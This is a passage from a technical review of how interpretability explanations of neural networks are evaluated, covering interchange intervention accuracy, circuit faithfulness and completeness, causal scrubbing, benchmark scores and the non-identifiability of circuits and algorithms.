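A random rotation gets an IIA of 0.60 because many patches should leave the answer unchanged, so an IIA of 0.72 is only 0.12 above that baseline. For the algorithm with both comparisons, replacing the learned rotation with a random one at one layer and token position lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53.

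The other control was a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task. DAS still found alignments in its first layer with an IIA of up to 69%, while others scored as low as 0%. Always guessing the most frequent answer would have scored 66%. The best of these directions pushed the output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between cases. Wu and colleagues could also find directions that pushed it towards "dog" and "give". These alignments scored 0% when the researchers changed the prompts or used another set of random weights.

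The directions in Alpaca carried over to new prompts. After training on one fixed price range, IIA was 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on another. It was 0.83 with irrelevant text before the question, and also 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". These results and the random controls make it very unlikely that DAS found the directions by chance. However, a random rotation is a weak baseline. Beating it shows that these directions matter more than arbitrary ones, but the researcher may still have named the variable incorrectly.

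The best score, 0.90, also exceeded Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. This can happen because the high-level model always gives the right answer, so a patch that corrects Alpaca's mistakes raises IIA. Wu and colleagues suggest that patches sometimes put Alpaca in a better state. But an accurate description of Alpaca should also predict its errors, which a high-level model that is always right cannot do.

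### Changing one attribute and leaving others alone

Replacing the whole activation for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo" can change the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" from "Europe" to "Asia". It would pass a test of the continent variable but also change the country, the language and everything else about the city. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods that locate variables, therefore use two scores. For a feature $F$ that is supposed to carry the attribute $A$:

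- **Cause** is the share of prompts about $A$ for which copying $F$ changes the answer to the source's value. After copying the continent feature from Tokyo, "Paris is in the continent of" should lead to "Asia".
- **Iso**, short for isolation, is the share of prompts about other attributes for which copying $F$ leaves the base's answer in place, averaged over those attributes. "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French".

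The overall score is $\tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on five kinds of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, using either entities or prompt templates that had not appeared in training.

| Method | New entities (%) | New templates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
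| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These figures should also be compared with a baseline. On prompts that the model answers correctly, a patch that does nothing has an Iso score of 1 and a Cause score of about 0, so it scores about 50% overall. The sparse autoencoder did slightly worse than that, and DAS only a little better. Standard DAS trains only for Cause, and copying its continent feature also changed the answer about the time zone in 62% of cases. Multi-task DAS adds a loss for each attribute that should stay the same, which reduced such side effects considerably.

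Even multi-task DAS could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues see this as possible evidence of how the model organises its knowledge. It also points to a problem with Iso as a criterion, because whether other attributes should stay the same depends on the algorithm the model uses. If a model first recalls a city's country and then works out the continent from it, changing the country variable should change the continent as well. Iso would count this as a failure even though the researcher had found a real variable. A low Iso score therefore counts against a feature only under a high-level model that computes the attributes separately.

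### What one average hides

An IIA of 78% could mean that an explanation is roughly right everywhere or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to distinguish these cases. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if, for every variable in the high-level model, copying in either direction between them gives the predicted answer. They then build a graph that links every consistent pair of inputs. The abstraction holds exactly on a set of inputs if they are all linked to one another. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so they search for large sets in which at least 98% of pairs are consistent.

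One test used GPT-2 small, trained to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, which is true if $o_3$ is true or if both $o_1$ and $o_2$ are. DAS found a site that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was true. When it is false, the final answer equals $o_3$, so a site that carries only $o_3$ appears to carry the answer.

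A calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the site carries only $o_3$, and each of the three statements is true half the time, independently of the others. In half of all pairs, $o_3$ is true in the source, and the patched answer is true, as predicted. In the other half, the patched answer is right only when $o_1 \wedge o_2$ has the same value in base and source. This conjunction is true a quarter of the time, so the two values match with probability $(3/4)^2 + (1/4)^2 = 0.625$. The expected IIA is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 = 0.81$, close to the observed value. A site that holds the wrong variable can thus reach about 80% without any noise in the network.

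Li and colleagues also studied how Gemma-2-2B retrieves one of ten people from a list of statements about, for example, who filled which cup. They tested the hypothesis that the model stores the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent with this hypothesis, but those pairs formed a clear group, mostly involving statements in the first three positions or the last. They then trained a classifier on the model's internal features to recognise such inputs. On new inputs that the classifier selected, IIA was 98%. The model seems to use position for statements near the ends of the list and something else for those in the middle.

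High consistency within a group is informative only if the expected answers in the group differ. In a third test, Li and colleagues trained multi-task DAS to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B. IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Within each of these groups, the expected answer is the same before and after every patch, so a patch that does nothing would also score highly. The 98% is therefore no evidence that the directions encode even these two languages. The same problem affects the inputs in the logic task for which $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is true, since the right answer is always "true". In the list task, however, the group includes different positions, so patches between them have to change the answer.

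### Confidence bounds

Researchers usually compute IIA from a sample of pairs, which adds sampling error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to bound it. If a researcher draws $n$ pairs at random and fixes $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured IIA differs from its true average by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence, 1,000 pairs give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of 1 point requires about 18,400 pairs. These margins don't hold if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, ranges that stay valid however often someone checks. A version that accounts for how much the results vary needs far fewer trials. In one case it confirmed an IIA of at least 90% after 64 trials, compared with 1,141 for the simpler version.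 Researchers can also test suspected failures more often if they reweight the results to match the original mix of interventions.

Finding rare errors still takes many interventions. Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation of a transformer that ranks the tokens in a sequence. The explanation is wrong only when the first token is the smallest, which happens with probability $1/\ell$ in a sequence of $\ell$ tokens. With their metrics, detecting the error with 95% probability took about $2.5\,\ell$ interventions, so the number of interventions depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network.

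A confidence bound applies only to the mix of inputs and interventions that the researcher chose. Asiaee took a network that classifies handwritten digits, compressed one layer from 512 to 256 units, and treated the smaller network as the high-level model. The test swapped each of these units between two images with a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.1, the network produced by the best compression method had an IIA of 99.0%. At 0.5, the same network had an IIA of 68.9%, and none of the methods reached 90%.

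Asiaee states that the method estimates a score but does not establish whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure. In the adding example, a researcher who always uses sources with the same $c$ as the base could certify an IIA close to 100% for $S$ at a site that holds the total. More such pairs would only narrow the margin around the misleading score.

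## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality of circuits

Interchange intervention accuracy tests one site and the variable it is supposed to carry. Most behaviours depend on many sites. Researchers describe these as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They compare the circuit with the full model, so they don't need a hypothesised algorithm.

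Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for their IOI circuit that later work has largely built on. Write $M$ for the full model and $C$ for the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference over many prompts when every component outside $C$ is ablated, and $M \setminus K$ is the model with only the set of components $K$ ablated. The criteria are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{faithfulness:}\quad & |F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small;}\\
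\text{completeness:}\quad & |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C;\\
\text{minimality:}\quad & \text{for every } v \in C \text{ there is a } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ for which}\\
& |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}
\end{aligned}$$

A faithful circuit performs about as well as the model. A complete circuit also performs about as well as the model when a researcher removes the same set of components $K$ from both. When $K$ is empty, completeness reduces to faithfulness. The full model trivially passes both tests, so a third criterion, minimality, excludes components that make no difference.

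### A model with two interchangeable heads

Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce a logit difference of 3.

| Heads left in place | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| Neither | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful because it and the model both give 3. Removing A from both leaves the circuit empty, so it gives 0, while the model still has B and gives 3. The completeness gap is therefore 3, which is the whole effect.

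The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal, although removing A alone changes nothing, because under the minimality criterion a researcher may remove B first. Removing A then lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. A third head that never affected the output would score 0 for every choice of $K$, so it would not belong in the circuit.

Two different models would produce this table. In one, both heads write the answer on ordinary prompts and a later step limits their combined effect. In the other, only A writes the answer, and B is inactive unless A is ablated. Completeness requires B in both cases, so a complete circuit can contain components that the model does not use on ordinary prompts.

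The criteria can also miss components that the model uses. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, head P adds 1 and head N subtracts 1. The circuit {A} and the full model both give 3, and both give 0 without A. The circuit is therefore faithful, complete and minimal, even though P and N each change the output. The set $K$ contains only parts of the circuit, so the test never removes P without N.

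### The scores of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, each at particular token positions. These make up 1.1% of all head-position combinations in GPT-2 small. The researchers left the MLP layers intact throughout. Ablating all MLP layers after the first makes the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads can't do it on their own.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues scored a simplified circuit. It contains the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the main heads that detect the repeated name, but not the negative name movers or the backup heads.

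| | Full circuit | Simplified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 26 | 13 |
| Faithfulness gap, with $F(M) = 3.56$ | 0.46 (13%) | 0.1 (3%) |
| Completeness gap, random sets and whole classes of heads | small | often large |
| Completeness gap, worst sets found by search | up to 3.09 (87%) | similarly large |

Judged by faithfulness alone, the simplified circuit is better, with half the heads and a smaller gap. But it omits both heads that lower the logit difference and heads that can raise it, so some of its errors may cancel, as those of P and N do in the example.

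Testing for completeness can show that a circuit is missing components. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their role. The simplified circuit has no backup heads, so it performs much worse than the full model after the same ablation.

Nobody can check completeness for every subset. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and each requires running both the circuit and the model on a sample of prompts. Researchers often define circuits by connections instead of heads, and a circuit with 963 connections has about $10^{290}$ subsets. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of subset: ten random ones, whole classes of heads such as all the name movers, and ten built one head at a time to make the gap between the circuit and the model as large as possible.

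Tests on random sets of heads and on whole classes of heads suggested that the full circuit was complete. But the targeted search found a set with a gap of 3.09, nearly the entire logit difference, so the circuit fails the completeness criterion as Wang and colleagues defined it. Most sets from the search mixed heads from several classes, and they could not explain why these combinations mattered. Testing a sample of sets can prove that a circuit is incomplete but can't prove that it is complete, because the worst set may be untested.

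The circuit did better on minimality. For each head, the researchers found a set $K$ for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, or about 0.04. This threshold is low, especially since the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each head. The backup heads matter least individually, and choosing different ones barely changes the circuit's behavior.

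One subset is cheap to test, namely the whole circuit. With $K = C$, completeness means that removing the circuit from the model should leave as little of the behaviour as removing everything. The circuit {A} fails this test, because B still produces the full logit difference. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses a check of this kind on circuits found by a program that learns to delete connections from GPT-2 small. The program's reward depends on a faithfulness score based on KL divergence,

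$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence from the full model when every connection is cut.

A program trained to raise a score may learn to exploit it, so Khadka added three checks that are not part of the reward. Removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, a random set of connections of the same size should not be faithful, and the circuit should contain the heads that earlier studies had identified by hand. On seven behaviours that the program had not trained on, the circuits passed the first two checks. They also contained 42 of the 44 components named in earlier work on six of these behaviours. The last check is the most informative because researchers found those components partly by studying what each one attends to and writes, as well as by ablation.

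### Causal scrubbing

A faithful circuit shows which components are enough for a behaviour, but not what information each one carries. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in 2022, extends the ablation test to cover both. The researcher draws a graph of the hypothesised algorithm, matches each step to a part of the network, and then replaces every activation that should be replaceable under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

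Take a network that receives three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and component C is irrelevant. The test runs as follows:

1. Pick a random input, for example (5, 6, 7), and start from the network's output.
2. For each component with a role in the hypothesis, pick another random input that gives the same value for that role. For A, the input (8, 0, 4) will do, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. For B it will not, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.
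3. Work backwards from that component in the same way, choosing new inputs for everything that feeds into it.
4. For components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as C, use their activations on any random input.
5. Run the network with all of these replacements at once, and average its performance over many repetitions.

If the hypothesis only divided components into relevant and irrelevant ones, step 2 would change nothing, and the procedure would only measure faithfulness with resampling. The additional replacements test the claimed meaning of each component. For interchange intervention accuracy, the researcher changes a variable and predicts a new answer, whereas here the researcher keeps every variable the same, changes everything else, and predicts the old answer. Geiger (2025) treats both kinds of test, along with circuit analysis, as special cases of causal abstraction.

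Redwood Research uses resampling because an activation taken from another input keeps the typical size and other general properties that later layers may depend on. Replacing an activation with zeros or an average loses these properties, so a resulting drop in performance might be unrelated to the task.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The score is 100% if the loss stays at its normal level and 0% if it rises to the level reached with randomly shuffled labels. A hypothesis about which heads matter and how two of them work recovered 88% of the performance. A similar one about how a third head works recovered 84%. Combining the two recovered only 72%, because a more detailed hypothesis allows more replacements, and a single run can then use parts of up to 51 different inputs. A score is therefore hard to interpret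 unless the reader knows how specific the hypothesis is. If a researcher claims only that every detail matters, nothing is replaced and the score is 100%.

The second test was about induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. The standard account of this mechanism recovered only 35%. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting information travel along additional routes and the model compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

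Causal scrubbing does not protect against artifact (b), a variable that co-varies with the real one. If number and spelling always change together in the data, a hypothesis about one allows exactly the same replacements as a hypothesis about the other, so both get the same score. Redwood Research acknowledges this limitation and describes another involving components like the negative name movers. On prompts where a simple rule gives the right answer, heads that counteract the rule only reduce performance. A hypothesis that leaves out these heads will make the rule look more effective than it is in the real model, which can hide the fact that the hypothesis also omits components that help.

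A member of the team later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have seemed to support an explanation, but it was unclear whether an explanation that scored 50% was mostly right or basically wrong. In the same comment, the team member proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs on which the model fails.

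Wang and colleagues had made one such attempt. Their circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name in 23% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence repeated the name that already occurred twice, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The test uses ordinary text and no ablation. The prediction is not very specific, though, and Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

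### The circuit scores of the MIB benchmark

By 2025, several automatic methods could propose circuits, and researchers needed a way to compare them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as a ratio:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. If the replacement activations come from a corrupted prompt, the empty circuit behaves like the corrupted run, and $f$ is the recovery score of a patch that restores the whole circuit.

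Most methods rank all connections by importance, so the size of the circuit depends on where the researcher draws the line. To avoid this choice, Mueller and colleagues score the whole series of circuits that a method produces. With $C_k$ as the circuit that contains a share $k$ of all connections, they define

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

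CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is high if a method finds components that help with the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is low if circuits perform like the model, neither worse nor better. The benchmark measures $f$ at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% and estimates CPR and CMD from these values.

The two scores can favour different methods. Suppose one method adds helpful components first and harmful ones last, so that the faithfulness of its circuits rises steadily from 0 to 1.4 as they grow to 20% of the connections, then falls steadily to 1 for the full model. Its CPR is 1.10 and its CMD is 0.24. If the faithfulness of another method's circuits rises steadily from 0 to 1 at 20% and stays there, its CPR is 0.90 and its CMD is 0.10, so it does worse than the first method on CPR but better on CMD.

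Researchers disagree about which of the two to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports CMD, while *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) puts it in an appendix. The second paper objects that a method that correctly identifies strongly harmful components will include them early, which lowers faithfulness in small circuits and makes CMD worse.

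Both scores reward methods that reach high faithfulness with few connections, so they partly measure minimality. But they give every circuit size equal weight, so half of the range consists of circuits with more than half of all connections. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections can add only about 0.01 to CMD if their faithfulness lies between 0 and 2. Researchers usually try to understand small circuits. Khadka's, for example, have at most 4% of the model's roughly 32,000 connections.

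Neither CPR nor CMD measures completeness. In the model with two interchangeable heads, A and B, a method that ranks A first reaches $f = 1$ with A alone. Adding B changes nothing, so both scores would be the same if B did not exist.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits have a CMD of 0.75. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, scores 0.03, as does EAP-IG, a more accurate version that averages gradients over several steps. Measuring the effect of each connection directly gives 0.02, but the same procedure gives 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, far worse than either approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few prompts for this slow method, or that the effects of single connections do not predict the effect of removing many together.

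Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, where they could check which connections each method had found. A perfect ranking of the connections scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5. One version of EAP-IG scored 0.71, as did a method that only measures similarity between what one component writes and what the next one reads. In GPT-2 small, however, their CMD scores were 0.03 and 0.42, respectively. A method with a better CMD may therefore not be better at finding the right connections, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ.

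The benchmark also gives early evidence that the type of ablation matters. Mueller and colleagues always evaluated circuits with activations from a matched corrupted prompt. CMD was 0.03 when EAP used such activations to find the circuit, and 0.29 when it used average activations. The higher CMD need not mean that the circuit is worse, because part of the difference comes from finding circuits under one condition and testing them under another.

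### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed the choices that go into an ablation test.

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, heads, separate inputs to each head, neurons, learned features |
| Part to ablate | A component, one connection, a complete path from input to output |
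| Replacement value | Zero, average, value from another prompt, random noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those not specified in the circuit |
| Direction | Disrupt a clean run, or restore activations in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same combination of choices. The studies' faithfulness scores are therefore not directly comparable.

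Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads at specific token positions, replacing their activations with averages, and recovered 87% of the logit difference. Ablating connections instead of heads gave much higher scores. Ablating at every position gave lower scores, and so, generally, did using activations from single prompts instead of averages, though for connections this difference could be due to chance. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections at specific positions, and the test that best fits this description gave a median well above 100%.

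Even small details affected the score. It rose with the number of prompts used for the averages, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. It also depended on whether researchers averaged the logit differences before dividing, or divided for each prompt and then averaged. Some single prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference was close to 0. Even without these outliers, scores varied widely between prompts. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, which $F$ cannot show because it is an average.

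Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do, so these are not just measurement errors. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program rather than trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its heads receives information directly from the input but uses only each token's position. Positions are the same in every text of the same length, so replacing this information with its value on another such text changes nothing, and the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing it with zero removes the positions, and the connection turns out to be essential.

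An earlier study tested three automatic methods on such models and concluded that they failed to find the true circuit. It used zero ablation to define the correct circuit, while the methods searched with resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods found the correct circuit perfectly. So even when the algorithm is fully known, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. For IOI, zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to produce the right name, including the information that a name should come next. Replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts preserves that information, so it tests only how the model selects between the names.

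### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Even if a score changes with the ablation, researchers can use it to choose between circuits as long as it always ranks them in the same order. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order stays the same. They compared pairs of circuits of exactly the same size, so that neither had an advantage from containing more of the model.

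A circuit's faithfulness score $F$ was the negative KL divergence between its outputs and those of the full model on 100 prompts, with zero, mean or resampling ablation. Its behavioural score $Q$ was the share of 100 other prompts on which its answer agreed with the full model's, always with resampling ablation. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the circuit with the higher $F$ has the lower $Q$.

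The tasks included four with published circuits: IOI, completing Python documentation, predicting the letters of an acronym, and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year. For Greater-Than, $Q$ is the share of answers that are a later year, whether or not the full model gives the same one. Ten other tasks used small models trained to implement a known algorithm.

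Geng and colleagues started from the known circuits and replaced between one component and 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit. With resampling for both scores, 4.4% of pairs on Greater-Than were misranked. With zero ablation for $F$, 53.4% were misranked, so choosing the circuit with the higher score was worse than choosing at random. In these misranked pairs, the preferred circuit's $Q$ was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. On IOI, however, misranking was most common with averages, at 24.7%, compared with 19.5% for zero ablation and 6.1% for resampling.

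The other experiment used circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and two other automatic methods: ACDC, which tests connections one by one and removes those with little effect, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four tasks with published circuits, and the average loss in $Q$ for pairs misranked with resampling.

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss with resampling (points) |
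|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 |

Changing the metric had little effect. With resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, the logit difference misranked 16.4% and the difference in probability misranked 17.6%.

The figures for resampling are less bad than they look, because many of the circuits are almost equally good. For example, the circuits that EAP-IG found for Greater-Than have an average $Q$ of 99.7%. Each prompt was run with activations from three others, so on a task with one answer per prompt, $Q$ is based on 300 answers and a difference of one point is three answers. $F$ and $Q$ also come from different prompts, so chance alone will reverse the order of some close pairs.

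Some reversals also arise because KL divergence and agreement measure different things. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 answers wrongly with a KL divergence of only 0.02, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 answers correctly with a divergence of 0.31. The losses with zero ablation are harder to dismiss because they average 11.8 points for Edge-SP.

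Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. The components of a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model. Ablation replaces that input, and one circuit may perform better than another with the replacement input for reasons unrelated to how well it captures the original computation. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the reversal also appeared on new prompts. They then restored the full model's activations on some connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged.

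In 96 of the 100 pairs, the search found a set of connections that, when restored, corrected the ranking on both the search prompts and new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically 17 connections leading into a single component. This is good evidence that the replaced inputs contribute to the errors. But the search could try up to 50 sets for each pair, and restoring the model's activations can supply information that the circuit would not have computed itself. It would help to know how often the same search reverses a correct ranking.

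$Q$, the measure used to judge circuits, is itself an ablation score. It measures how a circuit behaves when resampled activations replace those in the rest of the model, so a "worse" circuit is one that does worse under resampling. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is right. If Geng and colleagues had defined $Q$ with zero ablation, resampling might have appeared to be the unreliable method.

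Geng and colleagues give reasons to trust $Q$. In the models with a known algorithm, the correct circuits score between 97% and 100%, and $Q$ generally falls as more of their components are replaced. However, the published circuit for Python documentation scores only 34%, and three of the four automatic methods found circuits that score slightly higher on average. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. They also could not have avoided ablation by measuring the circuit's behaviour directly, because its components cannot run without some value for the inputs that the rest of the model normally provides.

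## Different explanations with the same perfect score

Two different circuits can both be perfectly faithful, and two different algorithms can both reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions of the analysis allow only one value for it. For example, if an electrician can measure only the total resistance of two resistors in series, the total is identifiable but the individual resistances are not. A total of 10 ohms could be 3 + 7 or 5 + 5, however precisely the electrician measures it.

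*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. It defines an explanation as an algorithm together with where in the network each step takes place. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. Two explanations conflict if they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places.

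### Every explanation of a small network

Nobody can check all possible explanations of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

They first ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron can have more than one possible label. For instance, a neuron that adds its two inputs can have the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if only 0 counts as false, and an AND gate if only 2 counts as true. A label is valid only if it fits the labels of the other neurons. Each circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

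Next, they took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

Some of these explanations differ very little. For example, a perfect circuit plus a neuron that has no effect is another perfect circuit. But the two algorithms compute different intermediate quantities, so near-duplicates account for only part of the ambiguity.

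The number of explanations increased quickly with network size. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median was 38 for the search that started from circuits and 8 for the one that started from algorithms. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Language models learn many more tasks but are also much larger, so these counts do not indicate how many explanations to expect for them.

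One could choose the explanation with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues report that this did not narrow the choice to one explanation in their networks. They also ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more neuron. Training does not force a network to compute its output in the simplest way, so the smallest circuit may not be the one it uses.

### Circuits in GPT-2 that share few connections

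In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicting circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2. Their program learns which connections to keep and sets what flows through the others to zero. After it found one circuit, they ran it again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500. Each scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, and removing either circuit from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

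Without the penalty, 20 runs from random starting points also produced different circuits, with only 20 connections common to all of them. Established methods were unstable too. Edge attribution patching found different circuits when Chen and colleagues replaced the names in the prompts, and ACDC found different circuits when it tested the heads of a layer in a different order.

The circuits do overlap, however. Even with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in all 20, and those 11 alone were enough to rank the right name higher in over 90% of prompts. Three of them were enough for 86.7%. Removing these three from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues excluded the three from the start, the program found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%. It still found good circuits for each of the two orders of names separately,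 which they take as evidence that no part is indispensable. But each order is an easier task, because a circuit does not have to detect the repetition. For example, if the repeated name is always the second one in the first clause, the answer is always the first name.

The three connections lead from the input through the first MLP layer to head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the correct name in the full model. The head probably helps here because the circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where it attends, so it attends equally to all tokens so far. Since it suppresses the names it attends to, it would then suppress the repeated name twice and the correct name only once. If so, the circuit gets the correct answer by a method the full model does not use.

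A stricter criterion reduces the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues also ran a method called edge pruning from several random starting points. When a circuit only had to rank the right name above the alternative, the two least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their connections. They shared 34.0% when a circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for all tokens.

Whether two circuits look alike also depends on how researchers compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared a normal model with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each model they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, and measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Many heads had equal scores,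 so the overlap depended on how ties were resolved. Taking tied heads in numerical order, as the program had done, gave an overlap of 0.666, which suggests that the models share a mechanism. Resolving ties at random gave 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same.

Sheng and Fu found a more stable result when they compared circuit sizes across models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. The order by size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. They recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they resolved ties, and how much overlap chance would produce.

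### Why an unrestricted alignment map can match any algorithm

The ambiguity becomes much worse if the alignment map, which says which part of a network's state stands for which variable, can take any form. Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They make five assumptions:

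1. The inputs are countable, so one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text, since there are only finitely many strings of each length.
2. Every layer is input-injective, which means that two different inputs never produce the same activations there. No layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds for transformers with almost any random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.
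3. Every layer is output-surjective, which means that for each possible answer, some set of activations at that layer makes the rest of the network give that answer. No real input has to produce those activations.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. Without any intervention, the network solves the task on every input.

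Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map with an IIA of 100%.

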